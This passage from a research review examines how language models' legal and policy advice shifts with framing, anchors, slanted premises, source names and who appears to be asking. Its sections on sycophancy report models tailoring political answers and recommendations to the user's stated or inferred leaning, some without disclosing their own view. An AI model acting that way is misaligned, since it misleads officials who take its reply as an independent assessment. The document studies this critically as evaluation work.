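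The parking contract shows whether the model follows numbers that carry no information, but it may understate anchoring by more plausible numbers. The tester could therefore keep the label "last year's budget" and state that a software error had replaced the true figure with a random one. This would change only the information the number carries, much as Englich and her colleagues did when they told judges that a demand was random. A further version with Xs in place of the figure would show whether the extra sentence has its own effect.

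*Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* describes similar experiments with people, which separately varied how relevant an anchor was, how extreme it was and whether participants had training in the perceptual estimation task. Expertise reduced the anchors' influence, unlike in the courtroom experiments. This may be because people can learn from the correct answers to perceptual estimates, while judges rarely find out what the right sentence would have been.

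The same design would work for damages, but the tester would need many repeats. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, models set compensation in an employment discrimination case without any suggested figure. ChatGPT 5 Thinking's awards ranged from $8 million to $35 million, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $20 million to $325 million. Some of this variation may be because the employer's description changed between versions of the case.

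Suppose a model's awards have a standard deviation of $8 million. With ten answers for each of two anchors, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $8 million × √(2/10), or about $3.6 million. A tester could then reliably detect only an effect well above $7 million. With 100 answers for each anchor, the standard error falls to about $1.1 million.

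## Describing outcomes as gains or as losses

A lawyer can make a claim look better or worse by changing how a number is stated. For example, a 60 percent chance of winning is also a 40 percent chance of not winning. Researchers have used two tasks to test how models respond to this kind of rewording.

In an advice task, a user describes one possible action, such as signing a settlement, and gives either the probability that it will turn out well or the probability that it will not. The model then recommends for or against it. In a choice task, such as the disease problem, the model picks between a sure outcome and a gamble, and the tester describes the results as gains or as losses. Choice tasks usually state every amount, so the model can calculate which option is better on average. It often cannot do this in an advice task, because the user has not said what is at stake.

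### Advice on the same odds

The main test of advice is FrameBench-HPS, the gain-loss benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026. A quarter of its 240 scenarios concern legal and consumer rights. In one, a user considering a settlement agreement in a workplace dispute asks what to do. The gain version gives a 60 percent chance that signing will lead to a favourable legal outcome, and the loss version gives a 40 percent chance that it will not.

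Seven models each received all 2,880 prompts, one at a time at temperature 0. They had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", score the risk of the action and their own confidence from 1 to 5, and explain briefly. In 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons, or 32.4 percent, the gain and loss versions received different recommendations.

| Change from gain wording to loss wording | Comparisons | Share of all changes |
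|---|---|---|
| "Uncertain" to "no" | 1,301 | 60% |
| "Yes" to "uncertain" | 681 | 32% |
| "No" to "uncertain", or "uncertain" to "yes" | 129 | 6% |
| Between "yes" and "no" | 42 | 2% |

Direct reversals make up only 0.63 percent of all comparisons, but in about one in five, the answer was "uncertain" under the gain wording and "no" under the loss wording.

At least 92 percent of the changes made the advice less favourable under the loss wording. This is good evidence that the choice between gain and loss wording matters, because a general sensitivity to small edits would make some answers more favourable and others less favourable.

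Ordinary variation between runs can't explain the result either. Zhang and colleagues had three of the models answer each conversational version of 32 scenarios three times. Answers to the same version differed in 7.1 percent of comparisons, while answers to the gain and loss versions differed in 34.3 percent, about 27 percentage points more.

| Model | Recommendation changed | "Yes" and "no" reversed | Rise in risk score under loss wording |
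|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, raises the average considerably. The other six models average about 27 percent. Their ranking is less certain, because in the conversational test Gemini 2.5 Pro changed only 14.1 percent of its recommendations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 32.0 percent.

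The effect was strongest when success was unlikely. The loss wording raised the average risk score by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20 percent, compared with 0.11 points when it was 80 percent. It also raised confidence by 0.79 points at a 20 percent chance, but lowered it by 0.14 points at 80 percent.

One possible reason is that the size of the printed number matters as well as the negative wording. The loss version shows the model "80%" next to the bad outcome when success has a 20 percent chance, but only "20%" when success has an 80 percent chance. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but someone could by writing some of the probabilities in words.

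The explanations changed along with the scores. Three annotators rated 140 pairs of responses without knowing which wording had produced which response. On average, they found that responses to the loss wording presented the action as riskier (3.51 against 3.24 out of 5) and guided the user more directly (3.55 against 3.23). They found no clear difference in how certain the responses sounded.

Zhang and colleagues do not break the results down by subject, so the 32.4 percent average isn't an estimate for legal questions. It could come from 20 percent in the legal scenarios and 36.5 percent in the other three groups.

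The legal scenarios also omit facts that a lawyer would need. The user with the workplace dispute doesn't mention how much the employer is offering or what would happen without a settlement, so "uncertain" is often the most sensible answer to both versions. The models' mistake was giving that answer more often when the user mentioned success. Stating both probabilities in every prompt removed most of the difference.

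### Outbreaks, storms and a reserve fund

Wording had much larger effects in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026), which used a choice task based on public risks. In the four scenarios, a disease outbreak threatens 600 people, a storm threatens 600 units of municipal equipment, a wildfire threatens 600 hectares of forest, and a financial problem threatens a $600,000 reserve fund. The safe option saves a third for certain, while the gamble saves either everything or nothing.

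Six models answered every scenario in both wordings. In the storm scenario, for example, the safe option was described as either saving 200 units or losing 400. In the outbreak and storm scenarios, the gamble had a one-in-three chance of success, so both options saved 200 units on average. In the other two, the gamble's chance of success was somewhere between 10 and 50 percent, so neither option was clearly better.

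The models had to pick an option without explaining their choice. In some runs, they could first read up to two, three or four of seven information cards, on subjects such as cost, timing and the worst case. The "gap" in the table is the share of safe choices under the gain wording minus the share under the loss wording, in percentage points. Almost every share is based on 120 runs.

| Model | Safe choices without cards, gain / loss wording | Gap without cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
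|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Without cards, every model was much more willing to gamble when the outcomes were described as losses than as gains. With cards, the gap between the two wordings was usually smaller, but it was clearly within 10 points in only 2 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit. GPT-4o-mini with cards chose an option in all 90 runs when it was described as preserving $200,000 of the reserve fund, but in only 19 of 90 when the same option was described as losing $400,000.

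### Did more information reduce the effect?

Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble. In the outbreak scenario, for example, the gamble takes effect about two weeks late and has unknown side effects. Under the gain wording, the models already chose the safe option nearly every time, so these reasons could only raise the rate under the loss wording, which would narrow the gap. The smaller gaps therefore don't show that reading more made the models less sensitive to wording.

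Suppose a model chooses the safe option 95 percent of the time under the gain wording (odds of 19 to 1) and 40 percent under the loss wording (odds of 2 to 3). If the cards multiply both odds by 20, the percentages rise to 99.7 and 93. The gap falls from 55 percentage points to about 7, even though the loss wording still divides the odds of a safe choice by the same factor.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's results look similar. Across all versions of the scenarios, including paraphrases, its gap fell from 30 points with no cards to 8 points with four. But Chandramouli and Gernand estimate, using a statistical model, that the loss wording cut the odds of a safe choice to about an eighth in both conditions.

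Some cards also described outcomes as saved and others as lost, so a model could receive both wordings before it chose. Models with cards answered in two steps, first selecting cards and then choosing, while models without cards answered at once. That difference doesn't affect comparisons between two and four cards, since both used two steps. From two cards to four, the gap shrank for four models but grew for Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini, which gambled more under the loss wording even though the extra cards mostly favoured safety.

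A fairer test would give each option equally strong points for and against, and would use more scenarios, since a single one can dominate the result. With cards, nearly all of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak scenario described in deaths, which closely resembles the disease problem. The models may have learned a typical answer to that problem from their training text, or the mention of deaths may itself have affected their answers.

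Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original four scenarios to 198 students. Among decisions made after opening at most one card, they chose the safe option 69 percent of the time in the gain scenarios and 49 percent in the loss scenarios. But the students saw the outbreak and fund scenarios only as gains and the storm and wildfire scenarios only as losses, so the topics may explain some of the difference.

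### Why reasoning models look stable

All six of those models answered without reasoning first. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared reasoning and conversational models on simple gambles. They found that the reasoning models were insensitive to gain-loss framing, while the conversational models were highly sensitive to it. The 20 models they tested included the reasoning models GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and the conversational models GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

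This seems to conflict with FrameBench-HPS, where Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 changed about a third of their recommendations. Much of the conflict is explained by the loss version Ge and colleagues used, which turns possible winnings into possible losses of the same size. Winning $100 and losing $100 are different outcomes, so their loss version changes the outcome itself as well as its description.

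| Option A | Option B | Better on average as winnings | Better on average as losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 (average 33.00) | 34% chance of 96 (average 32.64) | A | B |
| 80% chance of 5,000 (average 4,000) | 3,500 for certain | A | B |
| 10% chance of 7 (average 0.70) | 20% chance of 4 (average 0.80) | B | A |

A model that calculates averages should therefore switch options when winnings become losses, and the study's measure of consistency rewards switching. If a model picks option A in a share p of its answers about winnings and a share q of its answers about losses, its consistency on that pair is:

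1 − |p − (1 − q)|

In the second pair, someone who accepts a sure gain of 3,500 but gambles to avoid a sure loss has p = 0 and q = 1, which gives a perfect score of 1. Prospect theory predicts this pattern in people. Someone who prefers certainty in both cases has p = 0 and q = 0 and scores 0, although always disliking risk is not contradictory. The measure may partly explain why the 360 people in the study looked less sensitive to framing than the conversational models did.

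The result is good evidence that reasoning models calculate when they have the numbers. The three leading reasoning models chose much like a hypothetical player who always picks the option with the better average outcome, with correlations of 0.86 to 1, while correlations for the leading conversational models were below 0.5. In pairs of related open models, the version trained in mathematical reasoning was consistently closer to that player.

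Calculation helps less with advice. If a claim costs $2,000 to bring and has a 40 percent chance of paying $10,000, it is worth 0.4 × $10,000 − $2,000 = $2,000 on average, and a model can reach the same figure from a 60 percent chance of failure. But the FrameBench-HPS prompts rarely give enough detail for this calculation. Calculation wouldn't settle Chandramouli and Gernand's outbreak or storm scenarios either, because the two options in each have the same average outcome.

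The permitted answers also differ. Ge and colleagues required a choice between A and B, whereas the models giving advice could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and most changes in their advice were to or from "uncertain". GPT-5 switched between "yes" and "no" in 1.5 percent of comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 0.2 percent. We can't tell how often they would have done so if "uncertain" had not been available.

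The surrounding story may also affect the answer. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested how gains and losses affect the risks models take, and found that the description of the scenario also acted as framing. A workplace dispute has far more of this context than "3,500 for certain". Researchers could usefully test reasoning models on the same legal problem with and without amounts, and with and without "uncertain" as an option.

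Even without any change in wording, models can find probabilities harder to use when they are presented in another format. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs, the leading reasoning models mostly stayed close to the better average, but most of the open models moved much further from it. Lawyers often judge a client's prospects from the results of similar cases, so a model that handles stated odds well may still handle past results badly.

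### A vote on survival

The largest shift came from changing whose survival the prompt emphasised. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models to vote in an imaginary election in which everyone picks A or B. People who pick A always survive, while those who pick B die unless enough others pick B too.

One prompt began with the outcome for the individual: "If you choose option A, you will survive." The other described outcomes for the group, including that "everyone will survive" if more than half choose B. Each model answered each prompt 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of answers to the first prompt and 68.8 percent of answers to the second.

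The Claude models chose A in all 210 valid answers to the first prompt and B in all 200 valid answers to the second. For DeepSeek models, the share choosing B rose only from 25 to 35 percent, which chance could explain. Across all models, the share choosing B rose from 0.3 to 25.4 percent with visible thinking on and from 5.4 to 81.1 percent with it off. The mix of models may differ between the two groups, so thinking didn't necessarily cause the difference.

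Wang and Zhang treat the prompts as logically equivalent, but a reader has to infer part of each. The first doesn't directly state that everyone survives if at least half choose B, and the second leaves out what happens in an exact tie.

A more basic difficulty is that the best vote depends on how other people will vote. Choosing A guarantees your survival, so the only reason to choose B is to protect others who choose it. If all voters read a prompt that emphasises everyone's survival, more of them will probably choose B, which makes B safer and more useful, so a model could reasonably change its vote. A tester could check for this by adding the same forecast of other people's votes to both prompts. The same problem would arise in a policy question about a scheme that works only if enough people join.

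### Settlement offers

Settlement is the most natural legal example of a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. In the bargaining model in *AI and the law* (2024), a plaintiff should accept any offer above the chance of winning times the judgment, minus the plaintiff's legal costs. A defendant should pay up to the chance of losing times the judgment, plus the defendant's legal costs.

Suppose each side has a 50 percent chance of winning a $100,000 case and would spend $10,000 on a trial. The plaintiff should accept anything above $40,000 and the defendant should pay anything below $60,000, so a $50,000 settlement leaves both better off on average than a trial would. But the settlement is a sure gain for the plaintiff and a sure loss for the defendant, and each is choosing between that and the gamble of going to trial.

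Jeffrey Rachlinski argued in a 1996 article that this difference affects real litigation. *Gains, Losses, and Judges* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2018) summarises research finding that plaintiffs tend to accept settlements, while defendants tend to reject even favourable ones and gamble on a trial. The pattern reverses when a plaintiff is unlikely to win. Accepting a plea bargain is also a sure loss, yet the vast majority of criminal defendants plead guilty, so other pressures can outweigh the framing.

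Real plaintiffs and defendants differ in more than how they see the outcomes. To separate the effect of framing from that of legal role, *Decision making in civil disputes* (Gilliland and Dunn, 2008) gave participants scenarios that combined each role with a positive and a negative description. Participants on both sides were more willing to settle under the positive description. Legal experience doesn't seem to prevent such effects. In eight studies with more than 1,000 judges, Rachlinski and Wistrich found that framing influenced how they evaluated cases.

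Researchers do not appear to have published an equivalent test of language models that states the amounts. Such a test should keep the client's role fixed, because a plaintiff and a defendant face different outcomes and may rightly get different advice. For the plaintiff above, one version could describe the offer as receiving $50,000 and the other as giving up $50,000 of a $100,000 claim. Both versions should state the full amount of the claim, the legal costs and the chance of winning.

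The tester could then raise the offer in small steps and record the lowest one the model advises the client to accept. If that were $42,000 under the first description and $55,000 under the second, the wording would have changed the client's minimum by $13,000. A lawyer could weigh that figure more easily than a flip rate. Repeating the test with strong and weak claims would show whether the effect reverses when the plaintiff is unlikely to win, as it does for people.

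## Slanted premises and wording in policy questions

Someone deciding on a settlement has a specific offer to accept or refuse, but an official who wants policy advice often has to define the problem first. The wording of the question can then determine much of the answer. The official may name only one of several problems, assume a cause, leave out some options or reveal an existing opinion.

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted without stating it, which makes it easy to miss. "Has Anna skipped school again?", an example from *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), presupposes that she has skipped it before. According to AlgorithmWatch, *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain ChatGPT prompts that Peter Kyle wrote while he was the UK's technology secretary. In one, he asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to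 adopt AI. A good answer would first address whether they were slow to adopt it.

### A congestion charge as a traffic problem and a fairness problem

Suppose a city's file shows that a daily charge for driving into the centre would cut peak traffic by 20 percent, and that extra buses, at the same net cost to the city, would cut it by 10 percent. Some low-paid workers would pay the charge, and school runs make up only 5 percent of peak traffic.

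| Question | What the wording does | A sensible answer |
|---|---|---|
| "How should the city reduce peak traffic?" | Names traffic as the problem | Recommends the charge and mentions who would pay |
| "How should the city reduce peak traffic without costing low-paid workers more?" | Adds fairness as a requirement | Recommends buses, or a charge with exemptions |
| "How can the city stop school runs from jamming the centre?" | Presupposes a cause | Points out that school runs are a small part of the traffic |
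| "Should the city introduce a charge or widen the roads?" | Leaves out buses | Compares the two and mentions buses |
| "I think a charge is unfair. What should the city do?" | Reveals the official's view | Gives the same forecasts and sets out the trade-off |

The recommendation can reasonably change between the first two questions, because the second adds a requirement. The forecasts should stay the same for all five questions. The last question is harder, because an official may be entitled to decide how much fairness matters. A useful answer would explain that buses are the better choice if sparing low-paid workers the charge matters more than cutting traffic by a further 10 points.

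Helming and Marsh, in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, use a similar pair of questions in an invented dialogue between an official and a chatbot. Asked for the "best approach" to congestion, the chatbot recommends charging drivers as the most efficient solution. When the official asks for an approach that limits costs for low-income commuters, it recommends public transport. The first answer is at fault because the chatbot interprets "best" as "most efficient" without telling the official that this is a choice.

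### Two emails about AI regulation

Several governments have their own chatbots for research and summaries. The UK's Redbox had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, though the government was winding it down by October. Little is known about what officials type into these tools. When AlgorithmWatch requested the prompts of Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister, although he had said he used them for an hour or two a day.

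AlgorithmWatch therefore wrote prompts like those it expected officials to use. In one, a policy analyst asks for replies to two emails before a parliamentary hearing on AI. In the first email, the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, supports strong regulation because dominant firms might otherwise entrench their power. In the second, the office of Friedrich Merz, a centre-right politician, worries that sweeping regulation would burden smaller firms. Both offices ask what the evidence most strongly supports.

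The reply to Esken's office stated that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and the reply to Merz's office stated that it favoured caution about sweeping regulation, each with medium confidence. The replies could reasonably have emphasised different points, but they should have reached the same conclusion because the evidence was the same.

AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also expressed different concerns, and the prompt asked for replies that were "maximally helpful to this recipient". Any of these could have caused it. The organisation presents the pair as an illustration and reports that similar changes sometimes had no effect, so the example doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

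### The name attached to an argument

Other tests kept an argument the same and changed only its supposed source. A model rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to a university's economic institute, and at 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The explanation for the lower score was that the foundation was unlikely to hold this view.

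These source tests, described in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026), consisted of 26 runs, 15 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 11 with GPT-4o. Each run normally presented all the sources one after another in a single conversation, so earlier ratings could have influenced later ones. In eight runs, the ratings did not change.

A preregistered follow-up removed this problem by using a separate request for each rating. It collected 2,976 ratings of six fixed arguments from six systems. The table shows GPT-6 Sol's average ratings of two arguments about US AI policy.

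| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK, an antiwar group | Attributed to College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

If the model gave one group more weight regardless of the argument, the difference would be about the same for both arguments. The difference changed by 0.301 between the two arguments, so the effect of the name depended on what the argument said. The corresponding change was below 0.05 in every comparison for GPT-4o and for Jev, the answer-choosing system from the contract test.

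Loi argues that it can be reasonable to consider who is making a claim. When a conservative institute supports a carbon tax, its departure from its usual position may be a reason to take the claim seriously. This reasoning is sound when an official can't check a claim and has to rely on whoever made it, but it is a poor defence of the nuclear ratings. The task was to rate the strength of the argument attributed to the foundation, which is a separate question from whether the foundation really wrote it.

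### Who seems to be asking

Researchers often measure a model's political leaning by giving it opinion surveys. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether the results depend on who the model infers is asking. Sycophancy here means adapting an answer to suit the user. They collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared them with US survey respondents' answers. The table covers the 500 questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most.

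| Who the prompt described as asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Describing the asker as a university researcher auditing AI changed the first row's figures by no more than five points. This may be because the models already treated the usual prompt as coming from a researcher. When they were asked to describe the likely asker, 94 percent of responses named a researcher, pollster or academic. In a separate test on 30 questions, the models identified the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted 75 percent of the time when the asker was unnamed, 87 percent when the asker was progressive and 19 percent when the asker was conservative.

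This is strong evidence that a stated identity changes the measured leaning. The evidence that an inferred identity produces the usual left-leaning result is weaker, because a model's report about what the asker wants may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The wording of the prompt may also exaggerate the effect. It began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", which a model could take as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Prompts that introduced the askers as researchers at a progressive or a conservative think tank produced the same pattern, but with smaller shifts. Answers to a real official who mentions a minister's party may therefore shift less than those in the table.

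In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) ran the closest controlled test of policy advice, as opposed to survey answers. They first made six models choose a side on each of 50 contested policy questions, such as whether to replace means-tested welfare with a universal basic income. Then, in new conversations, a user who leaned towards one side or the other asked for help. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to 4 for how strongly it supported the side the tested model had chosen.

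Let a be the score when the user shares the model's choice and b the score when the user opposes it. Then:

influence of the model's own position = (a + b) / 2

influence of the user's position = (a − b) / 2

A model that fully supports whatever the user prefers has a = 4 and b = −4, so its own position has an influence of 0 and the user's has an influence of 4. For a model that always argues for its own choice, those influences are 4 and 0. For one that never takes a side, both are 0.

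On the policy questions, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly followed the user's leaning. Grok 4.6 pushed its own choice more. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88 percent of their replies. Two officials with opposite leanings could therefore get opposite recommendations from GPT-5.6 Terra and no recommendation from Claude Sonnet 5.

Because questions like these have no agreed answer, following the user's lean isn't always a fault, but it becomes one when the official treats the reply as an independent opinion. The opposite fault, criticising only the user's side, is also hard to notice. Across all the study's topics, when users had described the issue as a hypothetical question, 85 percent of the replies that criticised only their side did not disclose that the model had a view of its own. Pradhan and colleagues used one prompt template for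 each way of asking and did not include a user without a stated lean, so their results don't show how the same models respond to a paraphrase or a neutral request.

### False premises in a UN system

An official may also state something false without realising it. In *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment*, Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested how a system at the United Nations International Computing Centre responded to such errors, before the system's public release. The system searches World Bank documents and passes relevant passages to Apertus, an open Swiss model, which writes the answer. The researchers wrote 110 questions based on false premises, each in neutral, right-leaning and left-leaning versions.

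One question contained the false premise that a government hoped to attract public financing for infrastructure through a state-led investment unit, but the source document described private financing and a public-private partnership unit. Apertus accepted the premise and elaborated on public financing. The table shows how often each system failed to correct a false premise.

| System | Neutral language | Right-leaning language | Left-leaning language |
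|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus with documents | 92.7% | 90.0% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5 with documents | 81.8% | 70.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 without documents | 80.9% | 84.5% | 82.7% |

The headline figure of 92.7 percent is for neutral language, so political slant did not cause it. When given documents, GPT-5 corrected more premises if the language was slanted, perhaps because loaded phrases signal that a claim is disputed. Neither of the systems given documents clearly favoured one political side. A neutrally worded mistake may be more dangerous for an official than an obviously partisan one.

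The 92.7 percent also overstates how often Apertus failed to correct a false premise on questions it could otherwise answer. It answered only 15 of the 110 questions correctly when the premise was true. On those 15, it failed to correct the false version 8 times, or 53.3 percent, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 75 percent. Most of the other failures may have happened because the system did not find the relevant passage or interpret it correctly.

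The scoring is also imprecise. The researchers counted every answer that didn't correct the premise as accepting it, which could include refusals. The model that scored the answers also recorded a "correction" in 13.6 percent of Apertus's replies to true premises, where there was nothing to correct.

### When the user's views should count

A large change in advice can be what the user wants. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked five models to recommend one of 11 parties in Japan's 2026 general election. Their 36,300 prompts described invented voters by sex, region and whether they lived in a city, and most also gave the voter's position on the policy they cared about most.

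Stated policy positions moved recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details moved them by 0.5 to 7. For example, stated support for amending the constitution raised the share of recommendations for the ruling Liberal Democratic Party by 50 to 68 points. A voting adviser has to consider policy positions to be useful, so much of the sensitivity was a response to information that users meant it to consider.

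But not all of the recommendations were proper. The models mostly directed voters with left-leaning positions to the Japanese Communist Party, even though two other parties held equally left-leaning positions on issues such as the constitution and nuclear power. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the sources available to the models. The Communist Party's website and newspaper are freely accessible, while major Japanese news organisations block AI companies' web crawlers.

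That explanation is plausible, but the citations alone can't prove it. The prompts also listed the parties in a fixed order, so the study can't rule out that the order had some effect. Four leading models tested in March 2026 showed the same pattern. The voters' positions justified a move to the left, but not such a strong preference for one of several similar parties.

### How thin the policy evidence is

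There is far less evidence on policy questions than on legal ones. The legal studies include hundreds of appellate decisions and thousands of paraphrases. Even general tests of slanted wording include law but not policy. In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) built misleading premises into questions about 294 legal items and also covered medicine, finance and robotics. They found that a model with high average accuracy could still get at least one wording wrong on almost every item.

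Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing how the name given to an issue affects a model's answer. In *Framing Matters*, they retold US Supreme Court cases to emphasise values that favoured the side a model had not originally chosen. Three small models changed 40 to 49 percent of their decisions, compared with 19 to 25 percent after an ordinary paraphrase. An official who calls a charge "a tax on workers" instead of "a clean-air measure" does something similar, but nobody seems to have measured the effect of changing only that wording in a policy file.

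Most of the controlled evidence on how a user's stated lean affects answers to policy questions comes from the 50 questions from Pradhan and colleagues. Four public-risk scenarios test gain-loss wording, but the effect of using last year's budget as an anchor has not been tested. Other policy studies compare models rather than wordings. *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grok tended to assign a policy document to one dominant theme, while ChatGPT and Claude more often recognised several.

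Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, had four models divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas. The models gave pensions about 15 percent, compared with 40 to 45 percent in real budgets, and gave housing about four times its real share. The prompts mentioned housing shortages in both countries, which may have led the models to give housing more, although the prompts also mentioned ageing populations. Listing 12 areas may also have moved the answers toward an even split, which would give each area 8.3 percent. GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9 percent in Spain and 8.0 percent in Germany.

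All 48 budgets came from prompts that used the same description of each country and the same list of areas, so the study can't separate these effects from the models' own priorities. A researcher could separate them by removing the sentence about housing, or splitting pensions into several areas, and rerunning the budgets.

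## Whether models respond to changes that should matter

A model that ruled for the insurer in every case would score perfectly on every stability test but be useless to a court. Testers must therefore also check whether a model's answer changes when the facts or the law change in a way that matters.

### Paired testing

In a paired test, the tester edits the same case in two ways. Suppose a man takes a bicycle from a rack and a model classifies this as theft. One edit adds that he was wearing a green coat, which should make no difference. The other adds that he honestly mistook the bicycle for his own, which in many legal systems should lead to an acquittal.

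| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant edit | Correct | Unjustified change |
| Relevant edit | Missed change | Correct, if the new answer is right |

*Which Changes Matter?* has a measure for each row. Invariance is the share of irrelevant edits after which the answer stays the same, and change alignment is the share of relevant edits after which it changes. A model that always gives the same answer scores 100 percent on the first and 0 on the second, while one that tosses a coin scores about 50 percent on both. A simple way to combine the two measures is:

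discrimination = invariance + change alignment − 1

Both of these useless models then score 0, and a perfect model scores 1.

A weakness of change alignment is that it counts any change in the answer as a success, even if the model responds to the man's honest mistake by convicting him of robbery instead of theft. A stricter measure would count only changes to the correct answer.

Researchers also need to check that an edit meant to change the legal answer actually does so. One check in the *PROSE* checklist is whether the new fact already existed at the time of the offence, since returning a stolen bicycle a week later doesn't undo the theft. Another is whether the fact covers every act that could support the charge, since an honest mistake about one bicycle doesn't excuse taking two others.

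Models can be much better at ignoring irrelevant changes than at responding to relevant ones. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven models that grade texts, with thresholds set so that each kept its verdict after at least 90 percent of the irrelevant edits. On average, the models kept their verdicts after 94.5 percent of those edits but responded to only 31.9 percent of the edits that changed what they were supposed to be grading. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to 56.1 percent. A score that measured only stability under irrelevant edits would have made all seven look reliable. The study did not test legal judgments.

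### Precedent and sympathy in a war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran used a paired design and had GPT-4o decide a war crimes appeal. The materials came from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges and closely followed the real case of a Yugoslav army chief accused of aiding crimes by a Bosnian Serb army.

The relevant edit changed the precedent. In one version, the precedent required proof that the defendant had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes, which pointed to overturning the conviction. In the other, it required no such proof, which pointed to upholding the conviction. The irrelevant edit changed the defendant's character. He either regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal.

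GPT-4o followed the precedent and disregarded the defendant's character, while the human judges tended to do the opposite. The 2025 version of *Judge AI* reports that attempts to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like the judges failed.

The design also helps detect whether a model is recalling the real case. The appeal court overturned the conviction in that case, so a model that only recalled the outcome would have overturned it under both precedents.

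### A rule, a standard and a car accident

Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism*, used a more ordinary dispute, in which a driver injures his passenger and a court has to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs her damages. In the experiment, Kansas caps her award for pain and suffering at $250,000, while Nebraska allows the full $750,000.

Wyoming courts must follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts use a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment treats as the state where both people lived. The accident always happened in one of the two states while both people lived in the other, so moving the case from Wyoming to South Dakota should always change the answer, and making one person more likeable than the other never should.

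| Court | Place of accident | Correct law | GPT-5 correct | GPT-4.1 correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Kansas | 100% | 0% | 3 of 5 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Nebraska | 100% | 0% | 7 of 8 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | 100% | 100% | 16 of 25 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | 100% | 100% | 6 of 23 |

GPT-4.1 always chose the law of the state where the two people lived, whichever court was hearing the case, so it was wrong in every Wyoming case. The likeable details never changed its answer, so a test that varied only those details would have given it the same perfect score as GPT-5.

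GPT-5's perfect record covers 200 answers, 25 for each of eight versions. All the answers concern one accident, so they don't show how well GPT-5 would handle other disputes about which state's law applies.

Posner and Saran also doubt that the South Dakota cases have only one right answer, because the standard lets a court depart from the law of the parties' home state for several reasons. If they are right, some of the judges marked wrong may have used their discretion properly. The judges were right in 10 of 13 decisions in the Wyoming cases, where the rule is clear, and in 22 of 48 in the South Dakota cases.

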